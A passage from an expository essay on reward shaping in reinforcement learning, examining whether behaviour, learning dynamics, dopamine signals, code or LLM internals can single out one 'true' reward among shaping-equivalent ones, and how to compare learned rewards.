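Adding *curiosity bonuses*, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, can also change which policy is optimal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent neglects its task for a part of the environment that keeps changing at random. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with one such bonus tended to seek out danger, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls".

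Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) show that all such bonuses are a form of shaping if we redefine the task so that its states include what the agent knows. The value of a state then consists of the value of the information gathered and the value of the physical situation. A good curiosity bonus can therefore reward information as a means to an end, even if it looks like a reward for novelty itself.

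The distinction between the designer's objective and the agent's internal reward somewhat supports the privileged-reward view. If the agent gains a memory or plans further ahead, the best internal reward changes but the objective stays the same. The objective is therefore the right standard for judging success, and an internal reward can't replace it just because an agent does well with that reward.

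But the objective may not be a single reward function either. Sorg and colleagues say that a designer's goals define "a preference over possible behaviors", which the researchers represent with an objective reward and a rule for adding it up. If the designer has only this preference, many reward functions represent it equally well. Singh and colleagues' fitness function scores whole histories and need not divide the score among steps. Suppose the designer in the worked example scores the three routes at 9, 5.4 and 4. A reward of 9 for moving to L, 5.4 for moving to D, 4 for stopping and nothing at the goal or the exit matches these scores as well as the original reward does. The designer's objective singles out the original only if the designer meant to reward the particular steps that the original rewards.

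### Simplicity and natural interpretations

When nobody can ask the designer, one might prefer the simplest reward that explains the behaviour. In a maze with a hundred squares, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is very simple. A typical shaped version has a different number for almost every move, and it seems a strange coincidence that they all cancel out.

The idea works less well in the worked example. The original reward has three non-zero entries, but eight members of its class have only two. One of them gives −4 at the exit and −5 for stopping, and another gives 4 at the goal and −1.4 for stopping. No member has fewer than two, because the three routes must have different returns and only one of these can be zero. So if the simplest reward is the one with the fewest non-zero entries, the original isn't the simplest, and eight others tie for simplest.

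A supporter of the privileged-reward view could appeal to a richer notion of simplicity from the philosophy of language. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) sets out a common account, associated especially with David Lewis, of how words get their meanings. On this account, a good interpretation makes most of what people say true, or at least reasonable for them to believe (the principle of *charity*), and uses natural categories (the principle of *eligibility*). Suppose someone mistakenly says that their yellow front door is blue. Letting "blue" mean "blue, or this particular door" would make the statement true, but that meaning is too contrived to be eligible.

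For rewards, charity would require an interpretation to make sense of the agent's choices, and eligibility would rule out contrived reward functions. On this account, naturalness helps make an interpretation correct and isn't merely evidence that it is correct. So a natural reward could be the real one even if no further experiment would confirm it. But where several interpretations do equally well, there is no fact about which is correct. Those who appeal to eligibility would have to explain why a reward of 10 at the goal is more natural than a penalty of 4 at the exit and 5 for stopping.

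Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more fundamental problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who knows a person's policy but not how rational the person is. The observer has to infer both a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. Without further assumptions, the observer can't rule out any reward, because for every reward some planner would turn it into the person's policy.

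One might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest. For the agent in state S, these are:

- a planner that goes left whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere;
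- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for the alternatives;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for going left and 0 for the alternatives.

Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for any pair that explains the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so its program is close to this minimum length. Any reasonable pair also has an almost equally simple opposite, in which the planner minimises the same reward multiplied by −1.

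Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It must include exact information about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. All their results depend on the programming language, because in a contrived language the intended pair could be the shortest to write. They therefore assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

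This result bears only indirectly on the choice between the original and the shaped reward. The absurd pairs fit the agent's behaviour by changing the planner. If we already know that the agent maximises its expected return with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of zero no longer explains why it always goes left, and the sign-flipped reward would make it stop. The original and shaped rewards both still fit, and the theorem doesn't rule out simplicity favouring one of them.

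The mistakes also differ in their consequences. A helper that maximises the sign-flipped reward stops and gets 4 by the original reward instead of 9, whereas one that maximises the shaped reward loses nothing in the present task. Armstrong and Mindermann call it "unproblematic" that behaviour doesn't reveal a reward's scale or an added constant, and they don't discuss shaping.

The reasoning behind their proof carries over to a shaping class, however. Suppose the potential of each square in the hundred-square maze is the best return available from it. A short program can calculate these returns from the simple reward and the maze's layout, then output the shaped reward. So if the layout is given, the shaped reward's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the simple reward's by at most the length of that program, however large the maze is. The gap looks enormous only when complexity is measured by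 counting non-zero entries. Whether the extra code makes the simple reward the better explanation depends on how heavily one penalises it.

We also can't infer from simplicity that the agent is far-sighted. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they define what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't come from observation alone. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. An argument from simplicity to a true reward needs a normative assumption about the planner as well as a measure of simplicity.

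### Strength of preference

The choice of numbers seems to matter more when several people are involved. Suppose two people share the agent in the worked example. The first values the routes by the original reward, at 9 for left, 5.4 for right and 4 for stopping. The second values them at 0, 3 and 6. The totals are 9, 8.4 and 10, so the agent should stop if it maximises the sum. Doubling the first person's rewards doesn't change how that person ranks the routes or any gambles between them, but the totals become 18, 13.8 and 14, so the agent should go left.

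Shaping doesn't have this effect. The shaped reward lowers all the first person's returns by 2, so the totals become 7, 6.4 and 8, and stopping still has the highest total. Adding up rewards across people therefore requires a common scale, but it gives no reason to prefer the original reward to the shaped one.

Economists and philosophers have debated for decades whether preferences can supply the numbers that such sums need. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi offered two theorems to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Weymark (1991) summarises them in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The first assumes that individuals and society rank lotteries according to expected utility theory, and that society respects unanimous preferences. Social utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities,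 given a suitable choice of zero for the social scale. The second concerns an impartial observer who considers what it would be like to be each person, with that person's tastes and circumstances.

Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure well-being, and Weymark developed the objection. The utilities come from choices between lotteries, and Harsanyi had not shown that they also measure how much better one outcome is for a person than another. Taking the square root of every positive utility, for example, gives a scale that ranks the outcomes in the same way but has different gaps between them.

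In the worked example, the returns of 9, 5.4 and 4 have square roots of 3, 2.32 and 2. Measured in square roots, the earlier gamble with a 28% chance of going left and a 72% chance of stopping is worth only 2.28, so someone who maximised the expected square root would go right instead of being indifferent. If well-being follows the square roots, a person can choose by the original reward even though it does not correctly measure how much each route benefits them. The function that measures strength of preference would then lie outside the class, since no shaping or scaling turns one set of returns into the other.

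Greaves thinks the two sides had different ideas about what gives a concept its content. *Operationalists* think a concept needs a procedure for measuring it, and choices between lotteries provide one. *Primitivists* think we can grasp some concepts simply by introspection, and Sen wrote that his welfare numbers reflected introspection. Supporters of the class-only view often sound like operationalists, and supporters of the privileged-reward view like primitivists.

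Greaves rejects operationalism as too strict, because even physicists can't define mass by measurement without relying on other theoretical concepts such as force. Greaves also rejects primitivism as too lenient, because it would let someone invent the word "blorg", ask whether the Prime Minister's house is blorg, and insist that introspection gives the answer.

She suggests instead that "well-being" used to be indeterminate between several scales, as "mass" was in Newtonian physics. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed, and the older usage didn't settle which one "mass" referred to. Physicists could make the word more precise by choosing one. Harsanyi can likewise choose the scale that comes from lotteries without contradicting anything that was clearly true before.

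Charity gives some support to his choice, because a person's attitude to risk reflects how much a change matters to them, while a physical scale, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, might not. Greaves's conclusion is tentative, and Weymark (2005) continues the debate in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he doesn't think their proposal answers the objection.

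If Greaves is right, people can have good reasons to adopt a scale for rewards without having discovered the true one. Her argument also leaves open how to compare different people. Each person's choices give a separate scale, so she accepts that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a *weighted* sum and don't determine the weights. Other critics doubt that there is a precise quantity to add. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) note in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that many people think welfare consists of different goods that are hard to compare.

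The zero point of the returns also matters when the number of agents can vary. With a fixed group of people, adding a constant to someone's returns changes every total by the same amount, so the ranking of options stays the same. But suppose a designer is deciding whether to run one agent or two, and each agent will go left. Under the original reward, one agent contributes 9 and two contribute 18, so running two is better. Another member of the class has a potential of 10 at S, so going left returns −1. One agent then contributes −1 and two contribute −2, so running one is better.

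To choose between these functions, the designer needs a standard from outside the task, such as a judgement that not running an agent is worth exactly 0. Giving the agent the option of doing nothing in S would not help, because shaping lowers the return from that option too.

A standard for zero and a fixed scale together determine the returns of the three routes, which are 9, 5.4 and 4, but not how each return is divided among the steps. A reward that gives 9 for moving to L and nothing at the goal is still as good as the original.

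### Do the facts select the same reward?

In each case, the privileged-reward view needs something beyond behaviour to identify the real reward. The table lists each addition and the members of the class that remain in the worked example. The margins are 3.6 and 5 in every row, so the scale is already fixed.

| Basis for choosing | What it adds to behaviour | Members that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone values the moves only for where they lead | No reward for moving; 10 − c at the goal, 6 − c at the exit, 4 − 0.9c for stopping |
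| Objective for each step | The designer meant to reward these particular steps | The original |
| Best reward for a one-step planner | The agent's limitations and the designer's aim | Any that give more for moving left than for moving right or stopping |
| Fewest non-zero rewards | A known planner and this measure of simplicity | Eight, without the original |
| Strength of preference | A way to measure strength, and a zero from outside the task | Any with returns of 9, 5.4 and 4 |

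No reward function satisfies every row. If the moves have no reward, a one-step planner has no reason to prefer left over right. If all three returns are above zero, at least three rewards must be non-zero, which is more than the simplest members of the class have. Anyone who calls one member the real reward therefore has to say what they mean by "real", since the best reward to give an agent may be a bad description of what its designer wants.

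Some of these facts together pick out a single reward, however. Purpose leaves only the number c undetermined, and a standard for zero settles it. Stopping has to return 4, so 4 − 0.9c = 4 and c is 0, which gives the original reward. If a person wants L and D only for where they lead, and has a scale and a zero for the value of each route, there is good reason to say that the goal is really worth 10 to that person, even though the shaped reward predicts the same choices in the task.

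This argument depends on someone having those reasons and standards, and that may be the designer rather than the agent, as when evolution has made play rewarding for an animal. Finding the agent's own reward requires evidence from the agent.

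## What learning and internal workings can reveal

Two agents that both end up going left may have learned to do so at different speeds and through different internal processes. These differences might single out one reward in a shaping class, even though finished behaviour can't.

### Shaping and the speed of learning

Many programs learn by *Q-learning*. Such a program keeps a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is its current estimate of the return that follows. After every step it computes a *prediction error*,

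reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state) − (Q-value of the action taken),

and adds a fraction of this error, the *step size*, to the Q-value of the action.

Suppose that all Q-values in the worked example start at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the program tries each action in S once. Under the original reward, the Q-values of left and right stay at 0, because the moves give no reward and the Q-values in L and D are still zero. The Q-value of stopping rises to 2. If the program then always picks the action with the highest Q-value, it stops every time and never learns that going left is worth 9. Under the shaped reward, the Q-values are 1.25 for left, −0.55 for right and 1 for stopping, so the program goes left every time.

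The member of the class that rewards each action with its advantage, and gives nothing at the goal or the exit, is better still, because trying each action once is enough to rank left highest. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports an experiment with rewards of this type in 100 tasks. Q-learning was faster with the advantages than with the ground-truth reward. It was also faster with advantages estimated from 100,000 error-free comparisons, but by a smaller margin.

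### Wiewiora's equivalence

The comparison that seems to separate the members of the class assumed that all the programs started with the same Q-values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published as a research note in 2003) compares a learner that receives the shaped reward with one that receives the original reward but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s) in each state s. He proves that if the two have the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout learning.

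The table follows both learners through two trips along the left route. The potential is 2 in S and 5 in L, and the step size is 0.5.

| Step | Q-value with original reward, starting at Φ | Q-value with shaped reward, starting at 0 | Prediction error of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to L | 2 → 3.25 | 0 → 1.25 | 2.5 |
| L to goal | 5 → 7.5 | 0 → 2.5 | 5 |
| S to L again | 3.25 → 5 | 1.25 → 3 | 3.5 |

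On the first step, the original learner's error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the shaped learner's is 2.5 + 0 − 0 = 2.5. The shaped learner gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of its reward, while the original learner gets the same two terms from its higher Q-values. Equal errors produce equal changes, so the gap between the Q-values in any state s stays at Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next step.

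The gap doesn't affect choices either, provided the agent chooses by the differences between Q-values. After one try of each action, the original learner that started at Φ has Q-values of 3.25, 1.45 and 3 in S, each 2 higher than the shaped learner's. Wiewiora points out that the most common rules for choosing actions depend only on these differences. They include always taking the best action, taking it except for an occasional random choice, and choosing with Boltzmann noise.

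If an agent quickly comes to prefer the left route, it may be receiving a reward for reaching L, or it may have started with a high estimate of L's value. Its learning therefore determines the reward only in combination with its starting values. An observer who knows that the Q-values started at zero can tell the two explanations apart, but cannot get that knowledge from the agent's behaviour.

The same exchange between potentials and starting Q-values appears in engineering work. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the best return from each state as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid, and finds that the speed of learning still depends heavily on the starting Q-values. It then explores ways to get the benefit of good starting values by adjusting the potential instead. Wiewiora warns that when starting values are too low, the time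 an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task, and a badly chosen potential can cause the same slowdown.

### Where the equivalence fails

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions of this result "unrealistically strict", because the two learners must see the same sequence of samples. This requirement matters less for what an observer can find out, because even without it, each possible course of learning is as likely for one learner as for the other. After any given history, both learners choose each action with the same probability, and the environment responds with the same probabilities. Two separate runs will usually diverge by chance, but an observer could watch thousands of runs of each learner and find no systematic difference.

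Other conditions matter more, such as whether the agent's choices depend only on differences between Q-values. If an agent instead chose between left and stopping in proportion to their Q-values, then after one try of each action it would pick left 52% of the time with the original reward and starting values of Φ, but 56% with the shaped reward and starting values of zero.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, limits the equivalence to the *tabular* case, in which the program stores a separate number for each state and action. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so adjusting them until its outputs start at Φ also changes how later updates spread from one state to another, and learning may proceed differently. If the programmer instead leaves the initial parameters unchanged and adds Φ to the output as a fixed term, the errors and parameter changes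 are the same as with shaping.

The result also concerns programs that learn values directly from experience. A *model-based* learner first learns how the task works and then plans. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* cites a proof that some kinds of shaping make these learners more efficient.

An observer could use any of these exceptions to narrow down the reward, but only if they knew which learning algorithm the agent uses and how it was set up. For a person or an animal, this is at least as uncertain as the reward.

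### Watching a learner improve

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees every successive version of a learner's policy and tries to infer the reward that explains the changes. This provides much more evidence than the finished policy alone. But suppose the learner always changes its policy in the direction that increases expected return fastest. Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it changes neither that direction nor the rate of increase. Even a perfect record of the updates would therefore fit the original and shaped rewards equally well.

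Real learners have to estimate the direction from a few episodes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the agent uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return. After an agent stops in S for a return of 4, it becomes more likely to stop there again. Under another reward in the class, stopping returns −5, so the agent becomes less likely to stop there again. Single updates therefore differ between rewards in the class, although their average is the same.

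But programmers often subtract a *baseline* from the return to reduce the noise in these updates. An agent with the original reward and a baseline of 2 makes exactly the same updates as one with the shaped reward and no baseline, so the observer needs to know the baseline, just as they needed to know the starting values in the earlier case. The 2024 paper also assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. Otherwise, they couldn't tell the original reward from one twice as large, because doubling every reward and halving the rate leaves each update unchanged.

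Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume less about the algorithm. In their model, a learner receives rewards, and a predictor sees only the learner's states and actions. One version requires only that the learner is *no-regret*, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then do well by guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one. But for any method of estimating the size of the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for which the predictor's total error grows in proportion to time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the most one can hope to learn from such an agent is the optimal action.

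In the other version, the learner's choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational agent. The predictor can then recover the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, if it also knows the sum of all the actions' rewards. If we treat the three routes in the example as three actions, their original rewards are 9, 5.4 and 4, which add up to 18.4. Their shaped rewards add up to 12.4. The predictor can infer from the learner's behaviour that the highest reward exceeds the other two by 3.6 and 5, but it needs the assumed total to determine the rewards themselves.

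### Why prediction errors don't reveal the reward

If an agent's behaviour can't separate the members, perhaps its internal signals can. The obvious candidate is the prediction error, because the reward enters it directly. Write V(s) for the agent's estimate of the return from state s. The error is then

R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers the value of each state by its potential. With both changes, the error becomes

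R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)],

and all the terms in Φ cancel. For example, a fully trained agent with the original reward values S at 9 and D at 6, so its error when it goes right is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 9 = −3.6. With the shaped reward, it values S at 7 and D at 5, and its error is −1.1 + 0.9 × 5 − 7 = −3.6.

The formula for the prediction error is a case of potential shaping, with V as the potential. So the trained agent's prediction errors are again the advantages, the member of the class that is zero at the goal. Someone who recorded this signal and took it for the reward would conclude that the agent doesn't care about the goal.

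Neuroscientists once made a similar identification. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean recount how early experiments led researchers to think dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, converts experiences into a common scale of reward. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues then recorded dopamine neurons in a thirsty monkey that heard a tone shortly before it got fruit juice. The neurons' activity behaved as a prediction error does. At first they fired when the juice arrived, but once the monkey had learned what the tone meant, they fired at the tone instead, and their activity dropped if the juice failed to come.

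The usual interpretation is that the juice is rewarding and the tone signals that juice is coming. Another is that the tone has become rewarding in itself and the juice has become correspondingly less rewarding. If the monkey's values shift to match, both interpretations predict the same firing at every moment.

### What the dopamine experiments tested

Tests of the prediction-error theory usually assume that reward is proportional to something measurable, such as millilitres of juice, and that expectations follow a particular learning rule. Caplin and Dean object that a failed test might then refute only these extra assumptions. They ask instead whether *any* assignment of rewards and expectations would fit the data. In their idealised experiment, a person holds a lottery and then learns which prize it has produced, while a researcher measures the dopamine release. If dopamine encodes a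 prediction error, three axioms must hold:

- If one prize releases more dopamine than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that could produce both.
- If a prize releases more dopamine when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same is true of every other prize that both lotteries could produce.
- All prizes that the person was certain to get release the same amount.

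With only two prizes, these axioms are also sufficient for assigning numbers to the prizes and lotteries so that dopamine release rises with the reward, falls with the expectation, and is constant when nothing surprising happens. Larger sets of prizes need further axioms. The axioms also exclude rival theories. If dopamine responded to how striking an event is, a prize with a 1% chance would release more than one with a 99% chance, and swapping the chances would reverse the order, which violates the first axiom. If dopamine responded to reward alone, better prizes would release more even when they were certain, which violates the third.

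*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a test using data from 12 people who played lotteries with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning $5 and otherwise lost $5. The researchers couldn't observe dopamine directly, so they scanned the nucleus accumbens, a brain region rich in neurons that respond to it. Activity there satisfied the axioms, although it may have combined two signals with different timing. *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) reports that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex also satisfied them. Activity in the anterior insula did not, which shows that the axioms can fail and makes it more informative when they hold. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the insula activity might encode how striking an outcome is.

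*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) reports a matching signal in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields about 320 milliseconds after the outcome. But the science blogger Neuroskeptic describes a study by Max-Philipp Stenner and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of six epilepsy patients and found no unified prediction error there.

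Even where the axioms hold, they put few limits on the size of the rewards. Any renumbering that keeps the order of the prizes and lotteries fits just as well, because the function that turns rewards and expectations into dopamine can change to compensate. If winning $5 counts as 10, losing it could count as 6 or as −1,000. Caplin and Dean also consider a stricter theory, on which dopamine depends only on the reward minus the expectation. Even this theory doesn't determine the zero point. Suppose an agent is equally likely to reach the goal or the exit. With rewards of 10 and 6, it expects 8, so the errors are 2 and −2. If shaping lowers both rewards by 4, the agent expects 4 and the errors are the same.

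Other work does constrain the scale. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) compared dopamine responses with utilities derived from choices under risk, and found that the responses follow marginal utility, the extra utility of each further amount of reward. This is some reason to think the utilities found in risky choices correspond to something in the brain. The finding bears on the earlier question about strength of preference, but not on how a return divides among the steps that lead to it.

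A surprise can reveal more if it adds a step that the old task ruled out. Suppose the trained agent in L expects the goal but lands at the exit. Under the original reward, the error is 6 − 10 = −4. If the agent instead has the five shaped numbers and gets 5 for arriving at the exit from anywhere, the error is 5 − 5 = 0. Recording the error would distinguish the two rewards, but so would offering the agent a choice between the goal and the exit. If the shaping extends to the new step, however, the reward is 6 − 5 = 1 and the error is 1 − 5 = −4, the same as under the original reward.

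A researcher who could measure the agent's values as well as its prediction errors could solve the formula for the reward. On the step from L to the goal, the trained agent's error is zero and no reward follows the goal, so the reward for that step equals the value of L, which is 10 under the original reward and 5 under the shaped one. The researcher would need to know which level of neural activity represents a value of zero and how activity converts into units of reward. Activity after the episode ends might serve as the zero, if it reflects only the return still to come. The obstacle is therefore practical, whereas prediction errors alone are not enough to identify the reward even in principle.

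Caplin and Dean define reward and belief only by their relation to dopamine, and don't claim to have found rewards in this stronger sense. They hold that anyone who prefers one of several equivalent theories must find a richer setting where the theories' predictions differ. This is close to the class-only view. Caplin also asks whether the numbers recovered from brain activity are "rewards" in the usual sense of the word, and leaves the question open.

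### Rewards written in code

With a computer program there may be no need to infer anything. A program that learns by reinforcement usually contains a few lines that compute its reward, and anyone who reads them can see whether the goal pays 10 or 5. They can also check that the number matters. Suppose that someone overwrites the reward for the goal with 5 and trains the agent again. If the program uses the original reward, going left now returns 4.5 and going right 5.4, so the agent goes right. If it uses the shaped reward, the number was 5 already and the agent still goes left. (Subtracting 5 from whatever number is there would not separate the two programs, because both agents would then go right.)

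So there is a fact about which reward in the class the program implements, and specifying only the class leaves that fact out. A supporter of the class-only view can accept this and still call it a fact about notation, like whether a thermostat stores its setting in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

That reply works for a fixed task, but is weaker when the discount factor or dynamics may change. The implemented reward is the one to use for predicting what a program will do after such a change.

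It isn't always clear which function a program implements, though. The code might compute the original reward on one line and add the shaping term on the next. The agent learns from the sum, so one could call the sum its reward. But the program might instead store values V and add Φ to them whenever it computes an error:

R(s, a, s′) + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)].

Here Φ looks like part of the values. Moving the brackets makes it look like part of the reward without changing the arithmetic, so nothing in such a program's computation makes one description more correct than the other.

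In many systems the reward code runs only during training. Afterwards the agent needs only its policy or its Q-values, so deleting the reward code wouldn't change its choices. The code is then evidence about the agent's history, and whether the trained agent has a reward of its own is a separate question. The implemented reward can also differ from the designer's objective, since a designer may deliberately give a short-sighted agent a shaped reward or may mistype a number. If "true reward" means the function that the program uses, code can often settle what it is, but not what the program ought to pursue.

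### Looking for reward signals in trained networks

A trained neural network has no line of code that specifies what it values, so researchers have to look for reward signals in its internal activity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) did this in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, using language models that solve mathematics problems. As a model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict from these numbers whether the finished answer would be correct. The probe did about as well when they removed over 99% of its inputs, and they named the remaining ones "value neurons".

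The predictions were better than chance but modest. On the standard measure, guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one scores 1. Before the model had written anything, predictions from the value neurons scored 0.67 on average across four models and two sets of problems, while predictions from the length of the question alone scored 0.62. At the end of the answer, the value neurons' scores mostly stayed above 0.8.

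Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. In one model, this lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%. The effect was fairly specific to reasoning. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons lowered mathematics accuracy to 37.0% but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 percentage points.

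They also looked for "dopamine neurons" that encode prediction errors. They split answers into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success at each break by having the model finish the answer from there many times. They then trained a second probe to predict how this chance changed from one break to the next, and again a small share of the neurons was enough. When the probe picked the best of four candidate continuations at each step, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative method.

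None of this separates reward from value. The only reward in the study is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so before the final answer the prediction error is just the change in value. Suppose there is no discounting and a paragraph raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%. In the researchers' description, the paragraph earns no reward and the neurons encode a prediction error of 0.5. But one can also shape the reward, using the chance of success as the potential. The paragraph then earns a reward of 0.5, every value is zero, and the same neurons encode the reward itself.

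The researchers also chose the reward, since they trained the probes to predict correctness. A network can carry information about whether its answer will be correct without aiming at correct answers, just as a barometer carries information about rain without favouring it. Xu and colleagues cite two other studies that have the same limitation because both measure expected success. A 2025 study by Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and others predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, and a 2026 study by Hanwen Du and others distinguishes internal reasoning that leads to right answers from reasoning that leads to wrong ones.

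The removal experiments go further than prediction, but Xu and colleagues call them preliminary. Training the probe on other answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may just have unusually large activity, which a network can't easily do without. In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%, which looks more like general damage to the network than the loss of a reward for correctness. Better evidence of a reward would come from changing the signal to favour a different outcome, much like overwriting the number in the code, and seeing whether the network then pursued that outcome as competently as it had pursued the old one.

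## How to judge the claim that a learned reward is wrong but merely shaped

Researchers rarely have internal evidence that settles what an agent values. More often, they find that a learned reward has unexpected numbers even though the agent behaves well, and they conclude that the reward is wrong but merely shaped.

The claim that a learned reward is "wrong but merely shaped" contradicts itself on the class-only view, because a learned reward that differs from the reference reward only by shaping contains no error. A supporter of this view who makes the claim can only mean that the numbers look unfamiliar.

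On the privileged-reward view, the claim makes sense because a reward can misstate what a person values and still train the right behaviour. If a person really values the goal at 10 and the exit at 6, the worked example's shaped reward does no harm in training an agent for this task, but it would mislead anyone who used its numbers to learn what the person cares about.

The claim can also be relative to particular tests. The original and shaped rewards rank policies in the same order, but they predict different answers when people compare the step to the goal with the step to the exit. So the shaped reward is equivalent to the original on the first test and wrong on the second. Supporters of both views can accept this and check it with measurements, but only once the speaker has named the tests.

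### What to settle before measuring

The claim can be checked only if it specifies a reference reward, a behavioural test, a discount factor and the transition dynamics. In simulations, researchers usually write the reference reward themselves and generate the training data from it. Elsewhere, they have to say whether the reference reward is the designer's objective or the function the program maximises, since these can differ.

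The test determines which differences to ignore. If it concerns only how a reward ranks policies in a fixed task, we can ignore shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. If the dynamics may change, redistribution matters. If the reward will be added to other rewards, its scale matters too. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learns a separate reward for each of several human values and then combines them. The researchers compared the learned numbers with the original ones, and separately checked whether the combined rewards gave the same preferences.

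The shaping terms cancel at only one discount factor. With the method explained below, the distance between the original and shaped rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0 when the discount factor is 0.9 and 0.51 when it is 0.3.

The numerical difference between a learned reward and a reference doesn't show whether the learned reward is wrong or merely shaped. In the first section, the shaped reward had an average error of 2.32 and led to the right choice, while a reward with an average error of 1.1 made the agent stop. Some learning methods also choose among equivalent rewards by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation rule to select one member of the shaping class, so a numerical comparison of its output with a reference reward would partly measure that rule. Limiting the numerical error doesn't solve the problem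 either. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that any region of reward functions around an estimate, however small, includes some that differ from the estimate only by shaping.

Correlation with the reference reward is also unreliable if the shaping has not been removed. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports that this correlation only weakly predicted trained agents' performance. On a simulated four-legged robot task, one learned reward correlated highly with the reference but produced a poor agent. Shaping could explain part of this result, but so could poor training or errors in a few important places.

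Another common check is to train an agent on the learned reward and score it by the reference reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward can fail this check because the training algorithm didn't maximise it, while a bad one can pass because it happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment. In the worked example, raising the reward at the exit from 6 to 9 passes the check, since the agent still goes left, but it changes the policy order. Training can also take too many resources, so *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the learned and reference rewards rank a large set of trajectories, without training any policy.

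### Removing shaping and scale

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances between reward functions. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a canonical form, so that shaping and redistribution no longer make a difference.
2. Divide each canonical form by its size, so that scale no longer makes a difference.
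3. Measure the distance between the results.

A simple canonical form uses the values of some fixed policy. For each reward, compute the expected return V(s) that this policy achieves from each state s, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the expected value of

R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s).

Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels as it does in a prediction error. Taking the expected value over the next state S′ removes any redistribution of reward across next states. The policy must be the same for both rewards, but it doesn't have to be a good one.

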